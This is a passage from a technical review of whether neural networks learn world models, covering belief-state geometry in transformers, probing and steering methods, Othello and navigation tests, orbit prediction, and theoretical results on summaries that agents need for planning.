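Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which one networks learn. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks in parallel and gave each of the 432 combinations of symbols its own arbitrary number. The transformer received only these numbers, so nothing in its input showed that each token stood for five symbols.

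Shai and colleagues then counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The count fell during training from about 100 to 11, close to the 10 that separate beliefs need and far below the 135 that joint beliefs need by the same measure. The beliefs about different parts also lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Networks with 480 dimensions, enough for the whole joint belief, gave similar results, so limited space does not explain the finding. The 2024 work had suggested that a perfect predictor needs about as many dimensions as the smallest generator has states. The factored result shows that a perfect predictor can use far fewer when the process has suitable parts.

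A factored representation can be accurate even when the parts influence one another, as long as learning more about the state of one part would give an observer who has seen the tokens no further information about the others. Shai and colleagues also trained a network on a chain in which each part depended on the outputs of the parts before it, and this network learned a factored representation too.

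They then broke the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. A genuine token is informative about all five parts and a random one about none, but an observer cannot tell which kind a given token is. This links the beliefs about the parts, and keeping a separate belief about each part loses that link. Even so, the networks first settled on about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when the share of random tokens was small, but slowly added dimensions and predicted better when it was larger.

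A network stopped early in training may therefore have a summary that treats related things as unrelated. Shai and colleagues interpret the result as a built-in preference for factoring. Separate beliefs could also come first because they bring the largest early gains in prediction, and the training curves alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In all of these generators, the belief about each part corresponds one to one with the probabilities of that part's next symbol. So the experiments show how networks arrange predictive information, but they do not repeat the RRXOR test of whether networks keep distinctions that matter only later.

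### Interacting agents

In *Beliefs in Feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended this to agents that respond to one another. An agent here is a small random machine with a memory, whose outputs depend on its inputs. In the simplest case, two agents each take the other's output as input, and a transformer learns to predict the stream of outputs from both.

The agents influence each other constantly, but an observer who sees all their outputs can still track them separately, because the agents affect each other only through those outputs. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and left the rest of the vector alone. If the network uses this part of the vector, its predictions should change to those the new belief implies. The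 replacement moved them about 98% of the way. The method did not work on every process they tried.

The researchers also connected larger groups, in which each agent's output passes to the next. A joint belief about N agents needs 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 8N. For three agents, that is 728 dimensions compared with 24. Measured by the variation in their activations, the networks used almost exactly as many dimensions as separate beliefs need in groups of three to five agents.

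Hiding part of the record can make the necessary summary larger. In one process with two agents, an observer who sees both agents' outputs needs 8 dimensions. Seeing only one agent's outputs raises this to about 22, because each possible hidden output would have affected both agents, which links the observer's uncertainty about one agent to their uncertainty about the other. Trained networks showed the same pattern, with 16 directions on average accounting for 95% of the variation when the networks received the full record and 27 when they received half.

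### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A probe can recover information that has no effect on a network's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the original Mess3 network using a kind of intervention called steering. They used a probe to find the change in activations that should move the network's belief to a chosen point, and made that change just before the output. They compared the network's new predictions with those the chosen belief implies.

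Ordinary regression, used in the 2024 experiments, read the beliefs almost perfectly, but steering with it had almost no effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, read the beliefs less accurately but worked well for steering. A third method learned directly which directions change the output correctly, regardless of how well it could read the beliefs.

| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error after steering |
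|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.21 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each main direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ordinary regression has λ = 0. Suppose two directions each have a covariance of 0.001 with the belief, but one has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 0.00001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.001 and 100. A penalty with λ/n = 0.01 leaves the first weight almost unchanged and reduces the second to 0.1. In the Mess3 network, ordinary regression put over 90% of its squared weight on a single direction that hardly varied and had almost no effect on the output.

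The objection therefore undermines the original evidence but does not refute the whole claim. The network does use a plane that carries belief information, although the triangle is visibly distorted in that plane. The almost perfect fractal came from directions that the output ignores. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by testing how well each version steered the network, so a probe alone would not have identified the right plane. Their test also comes just before the output, and in Mess3 it cannot separate beliefs from next-symbol probabilities. It does not show that the network uses the plane to update its beliefs from one symbol to the next.

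A probe can also recover approximate beliefs from an untrained network, because even random weights mix recent tokens into the activations. A high R² therefore means little without an untrained network for comparison. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), probes recovered beliefs from trained transformers with an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 on easy, medium and hard processes. But the trained networks had no reliable advantage over untrained ones, and a predictor given only the last four tokens did as well or better. The trained networks of Riechers and colleagues did outperform untrained ones, and in the 2024 experiments the fit improved during training.

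### Evidence from large language models

The processes in these experiments are tiny. The 2024 work used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model's vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens. Nobody can calculate the correct belief state for English, and an exact one would need more dimensions than any residual stream has. A language model must therefore compress the belief state. Factoring is one way to compress it, but the experiments on factoring also used small networks and artificial data.

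Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave ordinary language models artificial data instead of English. They prompted six open models of at most nine billion parameters with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these processes were newly designed, and so unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

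For two of the four families of processes, the activations held information about the beliefs beyond what next-letter probabilities could account for. The probes found no such extra information in Mess3, where in theory there is none. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the last ten positions with another one. In the final third of the layers, this moved the predictions towards those that the new belief implies, while inserting an unrelated belief did not. They made the change by estimating how activations vary with beliefs, instead of predicting beliefs from activations. This avoids the inflated weights that Emneby and colleagues found.

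The results do not establish that the models track beliefs exactly. Qwen3.5-9B, the model Balcells and colleagues describe in most detail, typically predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The interventions also changed the next-letter probabilities contained in each belief, and it is unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects predictions further ahead. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. Some effects were weak or absent in the smallest model.

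*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) favours a different account of similar data. It compares several candidate algorithms and finds that interventions based on a "soft n-gram", a variant of prediction from the last few tokens, work best. Interventions on beliefs also worked in its main experiments, so the two accounts overlap. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe read the beliefs well, but replacing the entire vector at the chosen position did not change the predictions as intended. A probe may therefore be able to read a belief that plays no part in the model's output at that point.

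*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses a test closer to natural text. It hides a process with eight states in generated prose and trains a model on the result. Probes could read the belief about the hidden state from the trained model, but they could also read much of it from a control model that had seen the eight states just as often without learning how one state leads to the next. R² was only about 0.08 higher for the trained model, so most of the score came from detecting the current state in the text rather than from learning how the process moves between states.

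All of these tests require the experimenters to know the hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a way to search pretrained models without that knowledge. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. The method searches these directions for possible corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, then checks whether an activation's position between the corners helps to predict what comes next. This check should distinguish genuine beliefs from shapes that only happen to look like triangles.

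## Does accurate prediction show that a network has captured the process?

Accurate prediction is weak evidence that a network has captured a process, because many wrong summaries agree with the right one on almost every input in a typical test. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 holds no information about the board. But if the grid is 1,000 rows high, the model's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

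Perfect prediction would be much stronger evidence that a network has captured the process. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence also allows exactly the legal sequences of every length. This guarantee doesn't extend to a model that is right 99.9% of the time, since its few errors may fall in the cases where the state of the board matters.

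### The board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played, without the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation does not explain this accuracy, because a second network, whose training games never began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

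Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, but probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% of squares in an untrained network. When they changed the activations so that a probe's output showed one disc flipped, the network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

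Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes also work, with 99.6% accuracy, if they label discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc. The predicted set of legal moves then had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.7 without the intervention.

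These experiments show that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but not that it always works out its moves this way. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that describes the network's computation as a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of local rules rather than a single procedure. Probes do not show how consistently the network relies on the board, so they cannot settle this question.

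### Testing for the right states

The 2024 tests of Vafa and colleagues compare whole continuations instead of single predictions. They apply to processes with a finite number of states, in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that any two different states in the smallest description of such a process allow different sets of continuations. The difference may appear only after several steps. For example, suppose column 1 has two free places in one Connect Four position and three in another, with plenty of room elsewhere. Both positions allow the same next moves, but only the second allows column 1 to be played three times in a row. These states resemble causal states, but they depend only on which futures are possible, not on how probable those futures are.

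The *compression test* checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. For a network that gives driving directions, it works like this:

1. Choose a current intersection and a destination, which together make up the state.
2. Choose two different routes to that intersection.
3. Generate 30 continuations after the first route, using only turns to which the network gives a probability above 1%.
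4. Check whether the network also gives each of these turns more than 1% after the second route. A single exception counts as a failure.

A good summary may represent two routes to the same state differently, just as an optimal predictor may split a causal state. But if the network allows different continuations after the two routes, at least one set of continuations must be wrong.

The *distinction test* takes two different states and uses the shortest continuations that are legal from the first but not from the second. Recall is the share of these that the network also treats as legal only from the first state. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct. The Connect Four model with fixed probabilities has a recall of zero because it never distinguishes two positions.

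### Manhattan and Othello

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. Nearly 100% of the next turns each network predicted were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection from each network's internal representations at least 91% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

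They also tested two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks, one trained on championship games and one on random games. The last three columns of the table show how often each network completed a valid route or game with detours, in which the experimenters replaced some of its choices with random legal ones.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% of choices | 10% of choices |
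|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Altered shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The shortest routes average about 40 turns. When each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, about a third of routes contain a detour, which is close to the share that failed. A single wrong turn was therefore usually enough to make the network trained on the shortest routes fail, although a valid path to the destination always remained.

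The networks trained on random data did far better, but they also had much more data: 91 million random walks compared with 2.9 million shortest routes, and 20 million random Othello games compared with about 140,000 championship games. However, the network trained on altered shortest routes did no better than the one trained on plain shortest routes, despite having ten times as many routes. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity. Many different random sequences lead to the same state, so a network that treats those sequences alike predicts better during training.

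The compression score can make a network look worse than it is. Each test compares 30 continuations of 50 turns, or 1,500 turns in total, and a single disagreement counts as a failure. If disagreements were independent, a rate of one in about 2,000 turns would lower the score to 0.50, so the score does not measure the share of predictions that are wrong. The random-walk network scored 1.00 when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, and 0.50 when they compared full continuations.

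Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The reconstructed map had streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether random errors could explain this, they took correct routes and mislabelled turns at the network's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

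### The inductive bias probe

A network's outputs on its original task may respect the state of a process even if the network does not rely on that state when it learns something new. The 2025 work of Vafa and colleagues tests this second possibility. It measures inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit several. The procedure for Othello is as follows:

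1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 move sequences, each labelled according to the board it leads to.
3. Record the labels that the network predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network extrapolates from the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label each time, and two that lead to different boards should get different labels about half the time. The procedure gives a separate score for each of these expectations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

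A transformer trained on legal Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained transformer (0.71). It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, below the untrained transformer's 0.84. The trained network was worse at telling boards apart when they had the same legal next moves (0.46) than when they had different ones (0.63). Vafa and colleagues conclude that it groups boards partly by their legal moves. When they fine-tuned another type of network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the correct legal moves.

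A network can have useful information about the board and still get these low scores, because the probe measures which patterns the network extrapolates from a few examples. When Vafa and colleagues trained both transformers to predict whether a board holds more black or white discs, the pretrained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%.

### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals, with an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stopped moving.

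They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. A simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law for all five samples.

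A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network might not have been able to infer the force from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses are constant within an orbit, so the network only had to account for distance. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again recovered a false law.

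Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the strange formulas do not show that the network computes nested cosines. Getting a different formula for each sample may mean that no simple law fits the predictions. The result is good evidence that this network did not extrapolate according to Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it contains several other laws.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

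Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together, and a linear probe of its token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to past positions during training so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors.

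They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Two are enough to apply Newton's laws, because for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

and the acceleration depends on the force at the current position. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and continue along it.

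| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer record predicted more accurately, even though its information about the force was less precise. Liu and colleagues attribute the better predictions to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

For a single planet circling a fixed sun, the ellipse and the planet's place and direction on it determine its whole future, so they are as good a summary as position and velocity. The choice of summary would matter if another large body pulled the planet off its ellipse, because Newton's calculation can include a second force, while the fitted ellipse would no longer apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks based on forces would predict such unfamiliar cases better. Their evidence comes only from probes, and every orbit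 in their data had the same central mass, so the force depended only on position.

A low score on the inductive bias probe is therefore evidence only about whether the network uses one proposed description of the process. A network that stored orbits as ellipses could predict them perfectly and still extrapolate poorly to tasks that depend on positions and velocities.

### Video models and physical laws

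A video model has to infer quantities such as speed from images. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) cites work by Motamed and colleagues showing that models which produce high-fidelity video violate basic physical principles. Image quality is a poor guide to whether the physics is right, because a small object can move wrongly without changing much of the picture. A ball 10 pixels across fills about 0.01% of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image.

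Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider themselves studied world models that turn images into internal vectors and predict how these change under an agent's actions. They call such a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different physical states must have different vectors, and predicting the next vector must give the same result as letting the real system take a step and encoding the outcome. Writing r for the encoding, f for the real change and f̂ for the predicted change, the second condition is

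f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state s and action a. None of the three types of model they tested met this standard, even on simulated tasks as simple as balancing a pole on a cart. When trained on images, all three departed from the true motion of the pole within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Probes read positions more accurately than velocities, which a single image does not show.

A perfect probe result does not show that the predicted motion is right. In a control experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true physical state as the internal vector and added noise to the predicted changes. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the rollouts got worse.

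Evidence from simple video games is more favourable. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two learned simulators of Breakout and Pong, one of which generates images by gradually removing noise. Probes could read the game's state almost linearly, and interventions indicated that the simulators used it. This shows that a model trained to predict images can form a usable summary of a simple scene, but it does not show that the model will follow physical laws in unfamiliar scenes.

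### When a patchwork of rules is enough

A network may need only a collection of local rules. Late in an Othello game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a rule that allows any empty square rarely fails. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* argues that networks generalise by combining simple rules in ways that did not occur in training. The Othello network trained on random games is consistent with this. It may well use such rules, yet it passed the compression and distinction tests and handled detours.

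The architecture also favours local rules. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take one layer per move, up to 60, and the Othello network has eight. It has to compute many flips in parallel, so a large set of rules may be close to the best method available to it.

Whether the rules are good enough depends on how someone uses the network. The network trained on shortest routes would work well for a driver who always follows the suggested route, but a driver who misses a turn would often get directions for turns that don't exist. The tests can reveal such weaknesses only in the situations they sample. If a network's rules failed once in a million turns, the compression test would detect this in only about one pair of routes in 700.

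## What must an agent's summary of its environment keep?

An agent compares actions before choosing one, so its summary must predict the results of actions it has not taken. Causal states extend to this case if a past is defined as a record of both actions and observations. Two pasts are in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible sequence of future actions.

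A transducer is a machine that receives an input, produces an output and updates its memory at each step. It resembles a hidden Markov model, but has a separate table of transition probabilities, T(y|a), for each pair of action a and observation y. The belief update is the same as before, with T(y|a) in place of T(x). The epsilon-transducer is the transducer whose states are the groups of pasts described above.

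An agent's habits can make its environment look simpler than it is. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with one hidden bit and two actions. "Reset" sets the bit by a fair coin flip, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action the agent gets a reading of the bit, but the reading is sometimes wrong.

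Suppose that 10% of readings are wrong. After a reset and a reading of 1, the bit is 1 with probability 0.9. If the agent holds and reads another 1, the probability rises to 0.988, and a third 1 raises it to 0.999. An agent could hold any number of times, so the full model of the environment needs infinitely many states.

Now suppose that the agent holds once after every reset, and holds a second time only if the reading after the first hold is a 1. Five states are enough to predict everything that happens:

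- One state covers the moment before a reset, when the old bit no longer matters.
- Two states cover the moment before the first hold, one for each possible reading.
- Two states cover the moment before the second hold, when the last two readings were either 1, 1 or 0, 1.

Baltieri and colleagues also find five states for their version of this agent. A network trained on the agent's records could learn the five-state model and predict those records as well as possible, but the model gives no prediction for ten holds in a row. An agent that considers new plans needs a larger summary than an observer of its current behaviour.

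### Leaving out what does not affect reward

An agent can also manage without predicting everything it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total, so its summary can leave out anything that never affects the reward.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with three positions and a lamp. It can move left, move right or flip the lamp's switch, and it receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the right-hand end. There are six states, because the lamp can be on or off at each position, but the lamp doesn't affect the reward.

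Bisimulation is a standard way to merge such states. Two states are equivalent if they meet two conditions for every action:

- They give the same probabilities for the immediate outcome.
- They give the same probability of moving into each group of equivalent states.

If the outcome is just the reward, bisimulation merges the robot's six states into three, one for each position. It keeps the left and middle positions separate, although neither gives a reward now, because only the middle is one step from the reward. If the outcome also includes what the robot sees, and the robot can see the lamp, bisimulation keeps all six states separate.

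Value equivalence allows a model to leave out more. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from it, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where r is the expected reward, P gives the probabilities of the next state s′, and v(s′) is the value of that state. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same result as this formula for a chosen set of policies (rules for picking actions) and value functions v. Its transition probabilities can be wrong. If an action leads with equal chance to a place worth 10 or a place worth 0, a model in which it always leads to a place worth 5 gives the same value.

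The best-known case is MuZero, a program DeepMind published in 2020 that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. DeepMind trained the model to predict rewards, values and the moves that the program's search would choose. The model's internal state did not have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen.

These summaries can fail when the goal changes. If the robot's task becomes keeping the lamp on, a summary that holds only its position cannot be used to decide whether to flip the switch. In the other example, suppose the place worth 5 becomes worthless while the other two keep their values. The action is still worth 5 on average, but the model's estimate drops to 0. Planning for longer does not help in either case, because the summary or the model lacks the necessary information.

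### How much reward an approximate summary loses

A learned summary will usually be slightly wrong even for the goal it was trained on. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "information state" for a summary that is sufficient for choosing the best actions. An approximate information state has two errors:

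- ε is the largest error in the predicted reward.
- δ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next summary, measured here by total variation distance.

Subramanian and colleagues prove that a policy computed from such a summary loses only a limited amount of value. The bound can be derived as follows. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest values in the model, and let Δ be the largest gap between the true value of an action and the model's estimate. This gap has three sources:

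1. The predicted reward is wrong by at most ε.
2. The probabilities of the next summary are wrong by at most δ, which changes the expected future value by at most γδD.
3. The value the model gives to the next summary is itself wrong by at most Δ, which contributes at most γΔ.

So Δ ≤ ε + γδD + γΔ, which gives

Δ ≤ (ε + γδD) / (1 − γ)

By the same reasoning, the true value of the agent's chosen policy is also within Δ of the model's estimate, so the agent loses at most 2Δ compared with the best possible policy.

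If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and both errors are 0.01, the highest possible value is 10 and the agent loses at most 2. Errors in the next summary account for 1.8 of this bound, because they affect all later rewards. If γ is 0.99 instead, the highest possible value is 100 but the bound is 200, so it gives no guarantee.

The bound also changes with the goal, because ε depends on the reward. If the robot must now keep the lamp on, a summary without the lamp can do no better than predict a reward of 0.5, so ε is 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the bound then covers the whole range of possible values.

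Subramanian and colleagues show that an agent can learn such summaries from data. But the bound requires both errors to be small for every history, which a low average error in training does not establish. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) develops a version for systems where a single failure matters more than average performance, such as water reservoirs and power grids. This version requires only the range of possible disturbances, not their probabilities. Instead of a belief, the agent can keep the set of states consistent with its record, and the bound applies to the worst possible cost.

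### Small models and interpretable models

Developers who test an agent in a simulated environment may not know its goals or habits, so they need a model that no agent could distinguish from the real environment by acting and observing. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) asked how small such a model can be.

Bisimulation does not always give the smallest one, because it only merges states that behave identically. Consider a box with two hidden switches. An agent can set both to any combination it likes. It can also read either switch, but reading one scrambles both, so it can never learn the two settings together. The four combinations behave differently, and bisimulation keeps them all. But for every possible experiment, the probabilities satisfy

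(on, on) = (on, off) + (off, on) − (off, off)

If the agent reads the first switch, for example, the probability of "on" is 1 in states (on, on) and (on, off), and 0 in (off, on) and (off, off), so 1 = 1 + 0 − 0. A model can therefore replace the state (on, on) with the combination (on, off) + (off, on) − (off, off).

The smaller model's drawback is that it uses negative probabilities. A simulation cannot enter a state with probability −1, so the model gives correct probabilities for what the agent sees but has no sequence of hidden states that a person could follow. Rosas and colleagues, who call these numbers quasi-probabilities, know of no general algorithm that reduces a finite model to the smallest possible size using only ordinary probabilities. When quasi-probabilities are allowed, practical algorithms can do this for any finite model.

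The epsilon-transducer suits a developer who wants to know what an agent could learn. It is the smallest model whose state depends only on past actions and observations, and Rosas and colleagues prove that every other model of this kind reduces to it by bisimulation. A model that uses quasi-probabilities can be smaller. To trace a bad outcome back to its causes, a developer needs a model that can run backwards, which is possible only if actions affect the model's states in certain ways.

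These are mathematical results about models with known probabilities. They show that no single model is best for every purpose, but they do not measure how well people understand any of the models.

### Splitting a world model into modules

A developer can also make a large model easier to use by splitting it into parts. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, give a method for this. It starts from the joint probabilities of all the observed signals and, if they are known, the hidden variables:

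1. Find the smallest group of signals and hidden variables that can work as a separate transducer, with the remaining signals as its inputs. The test is whether the past gives any information about the group's future beyond what its present hidden state and its future inputs give.
2. Remove this group as a module.
3. Repeat with the rest until nothing more can be separated.

The paper illustrates the method with a solar-powered Mars rover. The camera images depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so these three form a navigation module. The battery and the internal temperature share a second module, because temperature affects the battery's efficiency and the heater needs the battery's power. The weather forms a third module, which the rover's actions do not affect.

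During the day the rover's goal is to reach a certain place, so it needs only the navigation module. At night it stands still and has to keep warm, so it needs the other two modules instead. A summary built only for the daytime goal would be useless at night, but a modular model lets the user drop a part and restore it later.

The method does not yet cover feedback, where past outputs influence future inputs. This seriously limits its use for agents, because an agent that reacts to what it sees creates feedback. When several groups are equally small, the choice of which one to remove may also affect the result.

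### Why an agent with many goals needs the transition probabilities

The lamp and rover examples suggest that an agent with more goals has to keep more information. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can always see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other.

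A goal in the theorem is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This δ is different from the error in the next summary.

Suppose we want to find the probability P that pulling a lever opens a door. In simplified form, the proof works like this:

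1. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: the door opens at most r times in n pulls, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them.
2. A competent agent picks the likelier option, unless the two are nearly equal.
3. Repeat this for different values of r. The agent's choice switches near the point where r/n equals P.

The agent's choices therefore determine an estimate P̂ of the probability, with an error of at most

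|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

This table gives the largest possible error when δ is 0.1.

| Goal depth | Error if P = 0.5 | Error if P = 0.01 | Error as a share of P, if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.049 | 490% |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.015 | 150% |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 47% |

Deeper goals give a smaller error because more trials can distinguish finer differences in probability. Depth can also compensate for poor performance. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 1,000 still determines a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.07.

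An error of 0.015 is small in absolute terms but large for a rare transition. An event with a true probability of 1% could appear to have a probability of 0% or 2.5%, so an agent can be competent in this sense and still have almost no information about a rare accident.

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no better method would help if the agent's goals must be met by its next step. A choice between two levers reveals at most which is more likely to work, and the agent would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.2. Such an agent may still have a model of its environment, but its behaviour doesn't require one.

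They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n.

Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a model of its environment. Their theorem shows that one can compute the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses them to plan. It also doesn't establish what an agent needs when it sees only part of the environment's state, as is usual for an agent that relies on a summary of its past.

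Adapting to a changed environment requires still more. If two quantities always change together, an agent can plan without knowing which one causes the other. Once something breaks the connection between them, the agent needs to know which causes which.

### Certifying part of a world model

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if a suboptimal policy depends only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal at which the agent does worse. Small shortfalls can multiply, so an agent with 99% of the best possible chance of completing a subgoal has only 0.7% of the best possible chance of completing it 500 times in a row.

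This objection limits the scope of the earlier theorem but doesn't refute it. The theorem applies at a fixed depth, and the failure may appear only at a greater depth. The proof also requires the agent to be competent at only n particular goals.

Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. They use goals for which the best possible chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, the error is at most

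1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The next table compares the two bounds for a transition with a probability of 0.5.

| Goal depth | Richens, δ = 0.1 | Lu, δ = 0.1 | Richens, δ = 0.01 | Lu, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.24 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.003 |

The newer bound is much tighter for reliable agents, but part of it does not shrink as goals get deeper, so the older bound is better for a less reliable agent with very deep goals. Richens and colleagues also show that their error falls roughly as δ/√n + 1/n when δ is small and n is large, so the real improvement is smaller than the table suggests.

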